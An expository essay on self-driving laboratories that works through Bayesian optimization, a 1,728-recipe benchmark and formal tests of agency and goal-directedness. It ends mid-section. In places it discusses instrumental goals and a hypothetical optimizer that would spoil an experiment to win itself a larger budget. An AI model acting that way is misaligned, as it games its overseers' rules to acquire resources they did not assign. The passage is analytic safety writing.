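# Restricted actions or narrow objectives: what makes closed-loop laboratories safe

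## What does a closed-loop laboratory decide?

A closed-loop laboratory, more often called a self-driving laboratory, is a set of automated instruments joined to an algorithm that uses past results to choose the next experiment. Researchers build them to find reaction conditions, catalysts, thin films for solar cells, and proteins when each measurement takes hours or is expensive and nobody can calculate beforehand which settings will work. Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, trace the idea back decades, to chemical reactors that tuned their own settings. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment, in 1990. These laboratories appeal to researchers because they can save experiments, and Snapp and Brown cite loops that needed 10 to 600 times fewer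 than a search over a regular grid to reach the same performance.

A campaign is one run of the loop, from the first experiment to the last, with one objective and one budget. Results improve over a campaign, and the loop does not try to gain money, access or control over its surroundings. This could be because its objective is narrow, because it can take only a few actions, because each experiment stands alone, or because its model covers little of the world. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what the algorithm chooses and what people have already chosen for it.

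### One cycle, start to finish

A recipe for a chemical reaction can be written as a list of settings, such as the solvent, catalyst, temperature and concentration. This list is called a parameter vector, and each parameter vector specifies one experiment. The algorithm receives past results as pairs of a parameter vector and the number the instruments measured for it. It uses these pairs to fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula called an acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score, and the settings with the highest score become the next experiment. The hardware runs the experiment, an instrument measures the product, and the algorithm refits the model with the new pair included.

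*Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes* (Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the handoffs between these steps are easy to see. The goal was to attach iodine to four related molecules. The optimizer, software from the Swiss company Atinary Technologies, chose among 12,036 combinations of molecule, solvent, iodine source, catalyst, amounts and temperature, and wrote its choice to a small data file. A separate program translated the file into commands for IBM's RoboRXN synthesis robot and into weights and volumes for a human operator, who loaded the reagents and started the run from a web page. The robot added the liquids, heated the mixture for two hours and passed a diluted sample to a chromatograph. The operator then checked the chromatogram and typed in the peak areas. From these the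 program calculated the yield and the conversion (the share of the starting material that had reacted) and returned both to the optimizer.

So a person took part in this loop at two points, and "self-driving" refers more to choosing experiments than to handling flasks. The choosing worked well. Eleven opening experiments covered every solvent, iodine source and catalyst at least once, and the optimizers then picked the rest in pairs. Two of the three optimizers that Schilter and colleagues compared got all four molecules past 80% conversion within 23 experiments, about 0.2% of the allowed combinations.

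Most closed-loop laboratories use a family of methods called Bayesian optimization, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives in a few lines of pseudo-code. The user measures some starting points and chooses N, the total number of experiments. The algorithm then updates the model, finds the combination of settings with the highest score, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches N experiments. It returns the best combination. Frazier puts the typical limit at a few hundred experiments and about 20 settings per experiment.

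### The running example: 1,728 recipes

A small benchmark will serve as the example throughout. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) studied a direct arylation, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two ring-shaped molecules. The reaction is a key step in the commercial synthesis of a drug candidate from Bristol-Myers Squibb. They varied it across 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and tune its behaviour), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, which gives 1,728 possible recipes.

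The researchers chose the 1,728 recipes from a plausible space that they conservatively estimated at a million reactions, based on about 100 ligands and 10 options for each other variable. They used chemical intuition and earlier studies to narrow the bases, solvents, temperatures and concentrations, and considered only phosphine ligands in the company's library, which left 70 ligands and 10,080 recipes. To get from 70 ligands to 12, they had software sort the ligands into nine groups by computed similarity, then picked from the groups by hand. They also dropped every bidentate ligand, the kind that binds to the metal at two points, as a simplifying assumption. The commercial process had used a bidentate ligand, so no optimizer working on the 1,728 recipes could have proposed that ligand.

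The chemists then ran all 1,728 reactions in advance, on 96-well plates in a glovebox, for 24 hours each. Most gave little or no product; a few gave nearly 100%. With the whole table on file, "running" an experiment meant looking up a number. This let Shields and colleagues restart the optimizer 50 times from different random openings, which nobody could afford at the bench. It also means that the famous comparison with chemists tested only the choosing, with no robot and no live loop. (They did use the optimizer on two further reactions, with chemists carrying out each proposed experiment.)

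### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. Before any measurement, it predicts the same average yield, with the same wide uncertainty, for every recipe. It also assumes that similar recipes give similar yields, and a formula called the kernel sets how fast this expected similarity fades as two recipes move apart. Each measurement shifts the predictions for nearby recipes toward the measured yield and narrows their uncertainty, but barely changes those for distant ones. Snapp and Brown describe the prediction for an untried recipe as a weighted average of the initial guess and all earlier results, with the nearest results weighted most.

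Some invented numbers show how one experiment informs the model mostly about similar recipes. Suppose the model initially predicts a 40% yield for every recipe, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the first experiment yields 72%. For a very similar recipe, whose yield the kernel correlates at 0.9 with the one measured, the prediction rises to 40 + 0.9 × 32 = 68.8%, and the standard deviation falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 8.7 points. For a very different recipe, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 43.2% and the standard deviation falls only to 19.9 points. Shields and colleagues point out that, for a given kernel, the uncertainty depends on which recipes were tested and not on their yields, so a surprising yield does not by itself make the model less certain about similar recipes.

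Ingredients such as ligands have to be described in numbers before their similarity can be calculated. Shields and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, from quantum-chemical calculations of each molecule's properties down to plain codes in which a 1 marks an ingredient as present and a 0 as absent. The elaborate descriptions performed somewhat more consistently, but the plain codes came surprisingly close. They also compared the Gaussian process with other surrogates. After training on 320 results from another reaction, the Gaussian process explained 73% of the variation in the remaining yields, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) 72%, and a straight-line model 51%. The Gaussian process is therefore a convenient choice, but any model that can give both a prediction and an uncertainty would do.

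### Expected improvement

The commonest acquisition function is expected improvement, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) traces to work by Jonas Močkus and coworkers in 1978. Improvement means the amount by which a new result beats the best one so far, and zero if it does not beat it. Nobody knows the new result yet, so the formula takes the average over everything the surrogate model considers possible. With a bell-shaped prediction the average has a closed form. *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* (2016) prints it for a quantity that one wants to make small; with the signs turned round for a yield it reads:

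EI = (mean − best so far) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (mean − best so far) / σ

Here the mean is the model's prediction, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term favors experiments with high predictions, and the second favors those with high uncertainty.

Suppose the best yield so far is 72% and two untried recipes remain. Recipe A has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 10 points, and recipe B has a predicted yield of 74% with an uncertainty of 1 point.

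- For A, z = (70 − 72) / 10 = −0.2, so Φ(z) ≈ 0.421 and φ(z) ≈ 0.391, and EI ≈ −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391 ≈ 3.07.
- For B, z = (74 − 72) / 1 = 2, so Φ(z) ≈ 0.977 and φ(z) ≈ 0.054, and EI ≈ 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054 ≈ 2.01.

The loop runs A, although the model predicts that A will yield less than the current 72% recipe. B would almost certainly add about two points. A will probably fall short of 72%, but it has a fair chance of adding ten points, and the formula doesn't penalize a shortfall because the 72% recipe remains available. The loop would still run A first if its predicted yield were 68%, but at 67% it would narrowly favor B.

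The next experiment depends on the result for A. Suppose A and B are so different that a result for one doesn't change the prediction for the other. If A comes back at 75%, the value to beat rises from 72% to 75%, and B's score falls from 2.01 to 0.08. If A comes back at 60%, the value to beat stays at 72%, B keeps its score of 2.01, and B is probably next. In both cases the algorithm puts new numbers into the same formula rather than revising a plan. It chooses each experiment only for the gain expected from that experiment, much as in what statisticians call a bandit problem.

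Another formula would have led to a different choice from the same data. The probability of improvement, which is only the chance of beating 72%, is 98% for B and 42% for A, so a loop using it would choose B. Snapp and Brown also describe the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple λ of the squared uncertainty to the prediction. B scores higher when λ is zero, and A scores higher when λ is above about 0.04. A person therefore decides how much the loop explores by choosing the formula and sometimes a single constant.

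The choice of selection rule makes a measurable difference. Shields and colleagues tried 14 rules on six older reaction data sets, with 30 random starts and 50 experiments per start. Expected improvement ended on average within 2 yield points of the best recipe on all six. Always taking the highest predicted yield was nearly as good on five sets and fell 6 points short on the other. Always taking the most uncertain recipe did worse than random choice on five of the six. Random choice ended only 3 to 9 points short, which limits how much of the result can be credited to the algorithm.

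In these tests the optimizer picked five experiments at a time, as a chemist might. The scoring formula was designed to pick only one, so Shields and colleagues had the software choose the top-scoring recipe, refit the model as if the predicted yield had been measured, and repeat until it had five.

### The optimizer against fifty chemists

For the direct arylation, Shields and colleagues turned the 1,728 stored results into an online game. Fifty people played, including process and medicinal chemists and engineers at Bristol-Myers Squibb, and faculty, postdocs and graduate students at four universities. Each could run up to 20 batches of five experiments, about 6% of the total, using only personal knowledge and the results as they came in.

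The chemists' first five recipes did better than the optimizer's, which were chosen at random, and the difference was statistically significant. After the fifth batch the optimizer was ahead on average. By the end, 28 of the 50 chemists had come within one percentage point of the best yield and 32 within five. Every optimizer run reached the best yield, typically within ten batches, after testing under 3% of the recipes in the table. The three best recipes all used a less conventional ligand, which chemists familiar with related reactions may have been slow to try.

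Many players stopped early because they believed they had finished, which makes the optimizer look better by comparison. Shields and colleagues therefore computed two bounds. If the early stoppers would never have improved, the optimizer wins clearly. If they would all have hit 100% in their next batch, a very generous assumption, the two averages are statistically indistinguishable. The rules also barred players from looking things up. The optimizer started with no data on this reaction, but its developers had tuned its settings on the six older data sets, so it had more prior information than the game's description suggests. The results show only that in 2021, on one table of 1,728 recipes, a Gaussian process with expected improvement was more reliable than chemists working from memory.

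### Adam and Eve

Some closed-loop laboratories choose among explanations as well as experimental settings. King built the two best-known early ones, which he called Robot Scientists, so his account of them is not neutral. Adam, which he and his colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, worked on the genetics of baker's yeast. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic, and gave each hypothesis a probability. It picked the experiments that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them on its own robotics, interpreted the data and revised the probabilities. Eve, which followed in 2015, screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery and used the results to decide which to test next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories and Adam as the ancestor of the more ambitious "AI Scientist".

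The two robots differ in what counts as a good result. Eve looked for compounds that scored well in a test, which is close to searching for higher yield. Adam looked for experiments that would change the odds between hypotheses, so an experiment with an unremarkable result could be the right choice if the rival hypothesis predicted a different one. Engineers today would call Adam's strategy active learning, which aims to reduce the model's uncertainty rather than raise a measured quantity.

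Adam could put forward a hypothesis and back it with experiments, which is a richer output than a list of temperatures. But its designers supplied the language in which it stated its hypotheses and chose the organism they were about, and it could run only the experiments that its equipment could perform. King lists Adam's main limitation as its narrow and highly structured domain, and Eve's as its restriction to fixed targets and to screening tests that people had configured in advance. As he describes them, neither machine could add an instrument, invent a new kind of test or take up a different organism or target, and choosing between hypotheses did not change that. King also says that the instruments, materials, objectives and permissible actions of present systems are largely set before they start.

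### What people fix beforehand

In King's scale of scientific autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a system that closes the loop within a given question sits at level 3, and the human role there is to specify the objective, the available actions and the operational boundaries. That matches practice. According to Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), users of the software by Shields and colleagues begin by listing the catalysts, solvents, temperatures and so on that they find plausible, and state how many experiments they want to run. Set out side by side, the two cases look like this:

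| | Direct arylation (Shields and colleagues) | Iodination (Schilter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yield | 0.9 × yield + 0.1 × conversion, both normalized |
| Allowed settings | 1,728 recipes | 12,036 combinations |
| Hardware and procedure | Well plates in a glovebox, 24 hours, all reactions run in advance | Robot with six reactors, two hours per reaction |
| Budget and stopping rule | Batches of five; at most 20 batches in the chemists' game | Batches of two, until all four molecules pass 80% conversion |
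| Left to the algorithm | The next five recipes | The next two combinations |

People also choose the surrogate model and the acquisition function. The algorithm does little more than choose the next experiment and, as data arrive, adjust some of the model's parameters, such as how much two recipes can differ and still be expected to give similar results.

People set the objective beforehand, but they may well change it during a long campaign. Snapp and Brown revised many settings while a robot ran more than 25,000 mechanical tests over two years. They recommend that operators keep adjusting the parameter ranges, the performance measure, the model and the acquisition function without holding up the experiments.

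In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language-model agent ran a Bayesian optimization campaign in July 2026 while an operator gave instructions by chat. The operator set the budget and the stopping rule in a message in ordinary English. The campaign already had nine valid measurements from an earlier session, and the operator asked the agent to run the remaining eleven autonomously, "for the moment", and to analyse each result as it came in. The agent could stop if the instrument that measured the yield found no signal, or if the yield stayed at zero for five or six experiments in a row. The agent took the campaign to 20 measurements with a two-part objective, yield and greenness. Work then continued on yield alone, in effect as a second campaign, and the best result was 58.81%.

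This division of labour is much the same at larger scale. *Bridging Innovation and Efficiency* (Formica, Wu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Atinary staff, describes a 2024 search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into methanol. There were over 20 million possible formulations, and the loop tested 144 of them in six cycles over six weeks. People carried the samples between stations.

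### Objective, action space, side effect, resource acquisition

The objective is the quantity that people set the loop to increase. In the running example, it is the yield of one product, as measured by a chromatograph. It can also combine quantities, as in the iodination loop, where people gave yield a weight of 0.9 and conversion a weight of 0.1 because they judged yield more important. The algorithm receives only the resulting number.

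The action space is everything the algorithm can output. In the running example it has 1,728 members, one of which includes "120 °C in p-xylene with ligand 7". In Frazier's standard problem it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each setting, so it is easy to check whether a proposed point lies inside. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists instruments, robots, safety and protocols as limits on the action space of a self-driving laboratory. Such an action space is restricted because somebody has fixed the list or range of settings. An open-ended action space contains actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things, whose effects nobody has listed. Restriction applies to outputs, and a permitted recipe can still have unwelcome effects in the flask, so laboratories often add safety limits on the settings.

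A side effect is a change in the world that the objective does not measure. Each arylation uses palladium and solvent, occupies a well for a day and leaves waste, but the yield measures none of this. Two recipes with equal yields score the same even if one produces far more hazardous waste. People can rewrite the objective to include or leave out an effect. The catalyst search's objective included cost and the unwanted by-product methane as well as methanol output, so a high price lowered a catalyst's score.

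Resource acquisition means gaining control of money, materials, equipment, access or running time beyond what people have assigned to the task. A loop that performs 50 reactions uses reagents and bench time, sometimes a lot of both, but acquires no resources in this sense. This is clearest for the number of experiments, N, which Frazier's procedure takes as a constant and never changes. Even if an optimizer would find a better recipe with 200 experiments than with 50, it has no output for requesting the other 150.

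## Is such a loop an agent?

Whether a closed-loop laboratory is an agent matters because an agent that pursues a goal competently may also pursue whatever helps with most goals, such as money, access or its own continued operation. Concern about these instrumental goals is one reason Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for a formal test for agents in *Discovering Agents*. If the loop is not an agent, this argument may not apply to it, but if it is, something other than a lack of agency must explain why it never seeks a larger budget.

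The answer depends on which of three things one counts as the loop. The first is the final recipe, a single parameter vector that a technician can repeat for years after the campaign ends. The second is the running system, made up of the surrogate model, the acquisition function and the instruments used during the campaign. The third also includes the people who chose the objective and the action space and who may revise both. Under the definitions below, the answer is not the same for all three.

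### If the chemistry were different

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that turns what the system has observed into an action. A firm that sets its price for profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

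Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse should go right. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it should go left, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would do so. The test for agency uses only changes that the mouse can learn about. It therefore relies on interventions on a mechanism, which alter how things work in every trial, and not on object-level interventions, which alter a single trial after the learning is over.

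A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the resulting policy, once frozen, generally is not.

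Anyone can run the test on a laboratory loop, because the yields of all 1,728 arylations are on file. The tester swaps the yields of the best ligand with those of a poor one, across all 144 recipes for each, and starts a new campaign. The first five recipes are random and may be the same as before. The yields are different, so the model and the later choices differ too, and the loop moves toward the ligand that used to be poor. If the software describes ligands by codes of ones and zeros, every ligand is equally unlike every other, so the loop should do as well on the altered table as on the real one. The final recipe stays the same, so a technician who repeats it after the swap gets a poor yield every time. The running loop therefore corresponds to the training process, and the final recipe to the frozen policy.

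The loop is designed to adapt to chemistry that is unknown at the start but does not change during the run. It can fail when the chemistry does change. Suppose a reagent spoils after the twentieth experiment, and the recipe that gave 72% now gives 30%. If the model treats measurements as exact, it has no uncertainty left about that recipe, so the expected improvement from repeating it is zero. The loop therefore never repeats it and may return a recipe that no longer works.

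### What the loop is directed at

The same test works for one variable at a time, and this is where I would expect it to be most useful for safety.

 

If the recipes at the highest temperature began to leave twice as much waste at the same yield, the loop's choices would not change. Kenton and colleagues use cases like this to distinguish the effects a system merely has from the effects it is directed at, since a system can be trying to affect a variable only if it would adapt to such a change. By this test the loop is directed at yield and affects waste only as a side effect. The chemists would probably notice the extra waste and remove those recipes from the list, or add waste to the objective. The loop and the chemists together are therefore directed at both.

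A finer version of the test shows what the loop is directed at for its own sake. The recipe determines how much product forms in the flask, and the amount of product determines the number the chromatograph reports. If the reported number is made independent of the product, changing the chemistry does not change the loop's choices. If that link is restored but the instrument converts product into a number differently, the choices do change. On this analysis, the reported number is the loop's utility, or final goal, and the product is a means to it. These labels depend on the model, however. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a modeller leaves the true utility out of the diagram, the test labels the variables that feed into it as utilities instead. A diagram without the chromatograph would therefore make the product the goal.

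An algorithm that maximizes a score inside a computer can still be directed at yields. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a system that recommends content to maximize the clicks a user model predicts, rather than actual clicks. Earlier work had deemed this design safe because it gives the system no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past behaviour, a change in how people react to the content changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system is still directed at people. Similarly, when the software refits a surrogate model after every experiment, the score depends on the yields of real reactions.

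A closed loop can still be an agent even though its surrogate only predicts and its acquisition function only ranks. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning design with a similar division, in which a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" chooses actions based on those estimates. A diagram that treats the actor as a mere mechanism leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Treating the actor and critic as two agents, or the whole system as one, avoids this mistake.

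*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, raises a harder objection. It argues that the earlier paper never defines what makes something a mechanism, and that the same causal model gets a different verdict depending on whether the modeller draws mechanisms in it. The loop has this problem because its program is a fixed function from past results to the next recipe. If the past results count as observations, swapping two ligands changes the inputs but not the policy, and the loop is no more an agent than the thermostat. If the campaign counts as learning, the policy changes and the loop is an agent. Learning is the more natural reading, because Kenton and colleagues also let their mouse adapt from one trial to the next, but it is still the modeller's choice.

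### Two descriptions of the same program

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the observer. An observer can describe any system as a device, by stating which output follows which input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimizes. They collect many possible descriptions of each kind, give each one a prior weight, and ask how probable the observed behaviour is under each collection. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

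P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is the average under the device descriptions. Shorter descriptions can receive more prior weight, which favours simple descriptions that predict the behaviour well.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled a device as a table of reactions, such as "wall ahead, turn right", and an agent as a system that headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device account was overwhelmingly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account was favoured by a factor of nearly a thousand. The agent account was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that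 balloon was so hard to reach that a reactive device was unlikely to get there. Both accounts fitted random movement badly, but the device account was slightly favoured.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is more clearly an agent, since a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

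The running loop lies near the thermostat. An agent in their formalism has beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule, a utility for each step, and a discount factor from zero up to one that sets how much later steps count. Suppose the beliefs are a Gaussian process, the utility is the improvement on the best yield so far, and the discount factor is zero. The agent then always picks the recipe with the highest expected improvement. The device description lists the same operations as steps of a program. Since the two descriptions predict exactly the same choices, only the prior weights can favour one over the other, however many experiments we observe.

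"It wants high yield" is a shorter description, but it predicts less. In the earlier example, an observer using it would have expected recipe B, which had the higher predicted yield, but the loop selected A using expected improvement. To predict that choice, the observer has to add that the loop counts only improvements, and only those from the next experiment. These additions make the agent description about as long as the program.

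The approach gives a strange result for the final recipe. Suppose this recipe is the best of the 1,728, and the observer already knows every yield. Each device description has the form "always run recipe k", with 1,728 equally likely values of k. The agents want one of four things (high yield, low cost, little waste or low temperature), each with its own best recipe. The observed recipe is then 432 times more probable under the agent descriptions (1/4 against 1/1,728), even though it is only a line in a notebook. Kenton and colleagues criticize the approach because it considers only what a system does, so it can mistake an accidentally optimal object, such as the rock in the pipe, for an agent. The recipe is not optimal by accident, but the pursuit of the optimum happened earlier, in the loop.

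### Goal-directedness as a number

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues measure it with maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. MEG is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

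The calculation starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the goal. A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches that level, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the competence. When there is a single decision, this policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. They then choose the β that predicts the actual behaviour best:

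MEG = average of ln(probability that this policy gives the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

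The same calculation applies to a late choice in the arylation campaign. Suppose that over many campaigns the loop picks the best recipe 90% of the time at this point, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 1,727. Let the utility be 1 for the best recipe and 0 for any other.

- The policy that fits best gives the best recipe a probability of 0.9 and each other recipe 0.1/1,727.
- The average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln(0.1/1,727) = −0.09 − 0.98 = −1.07.
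- A random guess has a log probability of ln(1/1,728) = −7.45.
- MEG is −1.07 − (−7.45) ≈ 6.4 nats, out of a possible 7.45.

The loop scores far higher than the mouse, mainly because it is much less likely to succeed by luck. A mouse that picks the right side half the time scores zero, while a loop that picked the best of 1,728 recipes half the time would score about 3.0.

The 90% is invented, but a real figure could be calculated. One limitation of MEG, according to MacDermott and colleagues, is that it requires running various policies in the system's environment, which is rarely possible. It is possible here because every yield is on file.

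The score depends heavily on how one writes the goal. For a loop that always picks the best recipe, the score falls from 7.45 to ln 12, or about 2.5, if the utility is 1 for any of the best 144 recipes instead of only the single best. The behaviour is the same, but a random choice would now succeed one time in twelve. MacDermott and colleagues found this pattern in a grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square and between 17 and 21 when it was two to four squares. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares.

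If the goal were "the best recipe", an early choice in a campaign would score poorly for goal-directedness, since the loop is still trying uncertain settings. If the utility were expected improvement itself, the loop would score the full 7.45 on every choice where one setting had the highest expected improvement. That is close to circular, because the program is built to maximize expected improvement. MacDermott and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which, given enough freedom to choose the utility function, any deterministic policy has the highest possible goal-directedness toward its own actions. They also note that a policy that reliably gets the worst outcome scores as high as one that gets the best, so a loop that sought the lowest yield because of a sign error would look just as goal-directed toward yield.

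### Goals that no recipe can affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness toward a utility that its decisions cannot affect (Proposition 3.3). If no decision influences the utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so assuming that the system pursues this utility predicts its decisions no better than random guessing.

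On this measure, a laboratory loop's action space therefore limits which goals it can have. If none of the 1,728 recipes changes the size of the company's bank account, the loop's MEG toward that account is zero whatever algorithm chooses the recipes, even if a far more capable planner replaces Bayesian optimization. Chemists can rule out whole classes of goals by restricting the outputs, without inspecting the algorithm.

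The limit is looser than it first appears, because a recipe affects heat, solvent use and waste as well as yield. Suppose the best recipes all need the highest of the three temperatures, and a late-stage loop always picks it. With a utility of 1 for the highest temperature and 0 for the others, MEG is ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The loop now has a positive score for heating the plate, a goal that nobody gave it. Kenton and colleagues' test can distinguish a loop that pursues heat from one that pursues yield. If the chemistry were changed so that yields peaked at the lowest temperature, a loop pursuing heat would stay at the highest, while this one would move. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and they suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

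The combination is useful for resources too. Suppose an operator grants 50 extra experiments to any campaign whose tenth result exceeds 60%. The recipes now affect the budget, so Proposition 3.3 no longer applies, and a loop that raises yields may appear directed at getting the extension. Now suppose the operator instead grants the extension only if the tenth result falls below 20%. A system directed at getting more experiments would spoil its tenth one. A loop that uses expected improvement picks the same recipe under either rule, because its formula counts only the gain from the next measurement, so it influences its budget without being directed at extending it.

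MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the distant outcome. So if the company's planners learn nothing about an experiment except its measured yield, the loop's MEG toward the planners' decisions cannot exceed its MEG toward the yield. Under that assumption, anyone looking for signs of a long-range goal could check the yields.

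### Functional agency

A graded definition allows finer comparisons with other machines. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the definition by Kenton and colleagues and require three things of an agent. It must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They grade each ability in three steps:

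- Action generation can be reactive (a response to the current input), stateful (based on a stored summary of the situation) or epistemic (based on flexible knowledge and beliefs).
- An outcome model can capture association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if one does something) or counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).
- Adaptation can be contextual (different behaviour in a different context), parametric (a change in the rule's parameters) or reflective (a reconsidered strategy).

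Miehling and colleagues do not grade a self-driving laboratory, but their definitions suggest how to grade one. The loop is stateful because the surrogate model summarizes earlier results. Its outcome model is interventional because it learns from settings the loop chose, so it predicts the result of setting the temperature to a given value. It cannot represent what yesterday's flask would have produced with another base. Adaptation is parametric because refitting changes the model's parameters but not the fitting procedure.

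| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Closed-loop laboratory | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

The loop therefore gets, in effect, the same grades as a gripper that updates its grip after failures. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat from functional agency because it cannot adapt when its outcome model changes. Their grades for the language model are debatable and concern the model without tools. Even so, the comparison shows that the scales do not measure how much a system can affect. The language model ranks below the gripper on two of the scales, although it can send messages and run code when connected to a computer.

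The final recipe can't be graded on these scales because it generates no actions and models nothing. Counting the designers as part of the loop raises every grade to the human level. King's robot Adam, which chose between hypotheses, would arguably rank above an ordinary yield optimizer in action generation.

### Accounts that ask for more

All of these definitions allow the goal to come from outside. Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in means, and distinguish it from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. They associate the stronger requirement with Barandiaran and colleagues, who wrote in 2009 that many definitions of agency rest on undefined terms such as "sensing" and "goal". A closed-loop laboratory clearly does not generate its own goals. People wrote the 0.9 and the 0.1 into the iodination objective, and the loop could not change them.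 Of the three objects, only the loop together with its designers sets its own goals, because the designers set them.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system processes information instead of at its goals. They argue that observers cannot tell real agency from an imitation by behaviour alone. Their Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but combine past and present inputs in a fixed way. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes how it combines inputs. They hold that agency requires Class III processing, but that this is not sufficient. They put ordinary thermostats, even those that adjust their threshold, in the lower classes.

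A Bayesian optimization loop can be Class II or arguably Class III, depending on one software setting. With a fixed kernel, the yields never change how much weight each earlier result gets in a prediction. The loop has memory but a fixed rule, which makes it Class II. If the software also refits the kernel, re-estimating from the data how far similarity extends, the yields change the weights, and the loop is arguably Class III. It seems odd for agency to depend on this setting, but a defender could reply that the condition is necessary for agency, not sufficient.

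In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that agency requires five elements at once: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation. A loop has measurements, feedback and limits on its settings. It does not weigh whether an experiment is worth running today or whether it would be better to wait or ask, but runs one experiment after another until the budget ends. The paper is a theoretical proposal from a company and reports no experiments, but its distinction between regulating toward a target and judging whether the target matters now clearly describes what the loop lacks.

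Kagan and colleagues also mention accounts that require a first-person perspective or a sense of ownership over decisions. Nobody has offered evidence that a Gaussian process has either. The lenient and demanding definitions therefore don't really conflict over the loop, because under both it adjusts its actions to raise a number it did not choose.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case consists of variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and MEG cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that wanders. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

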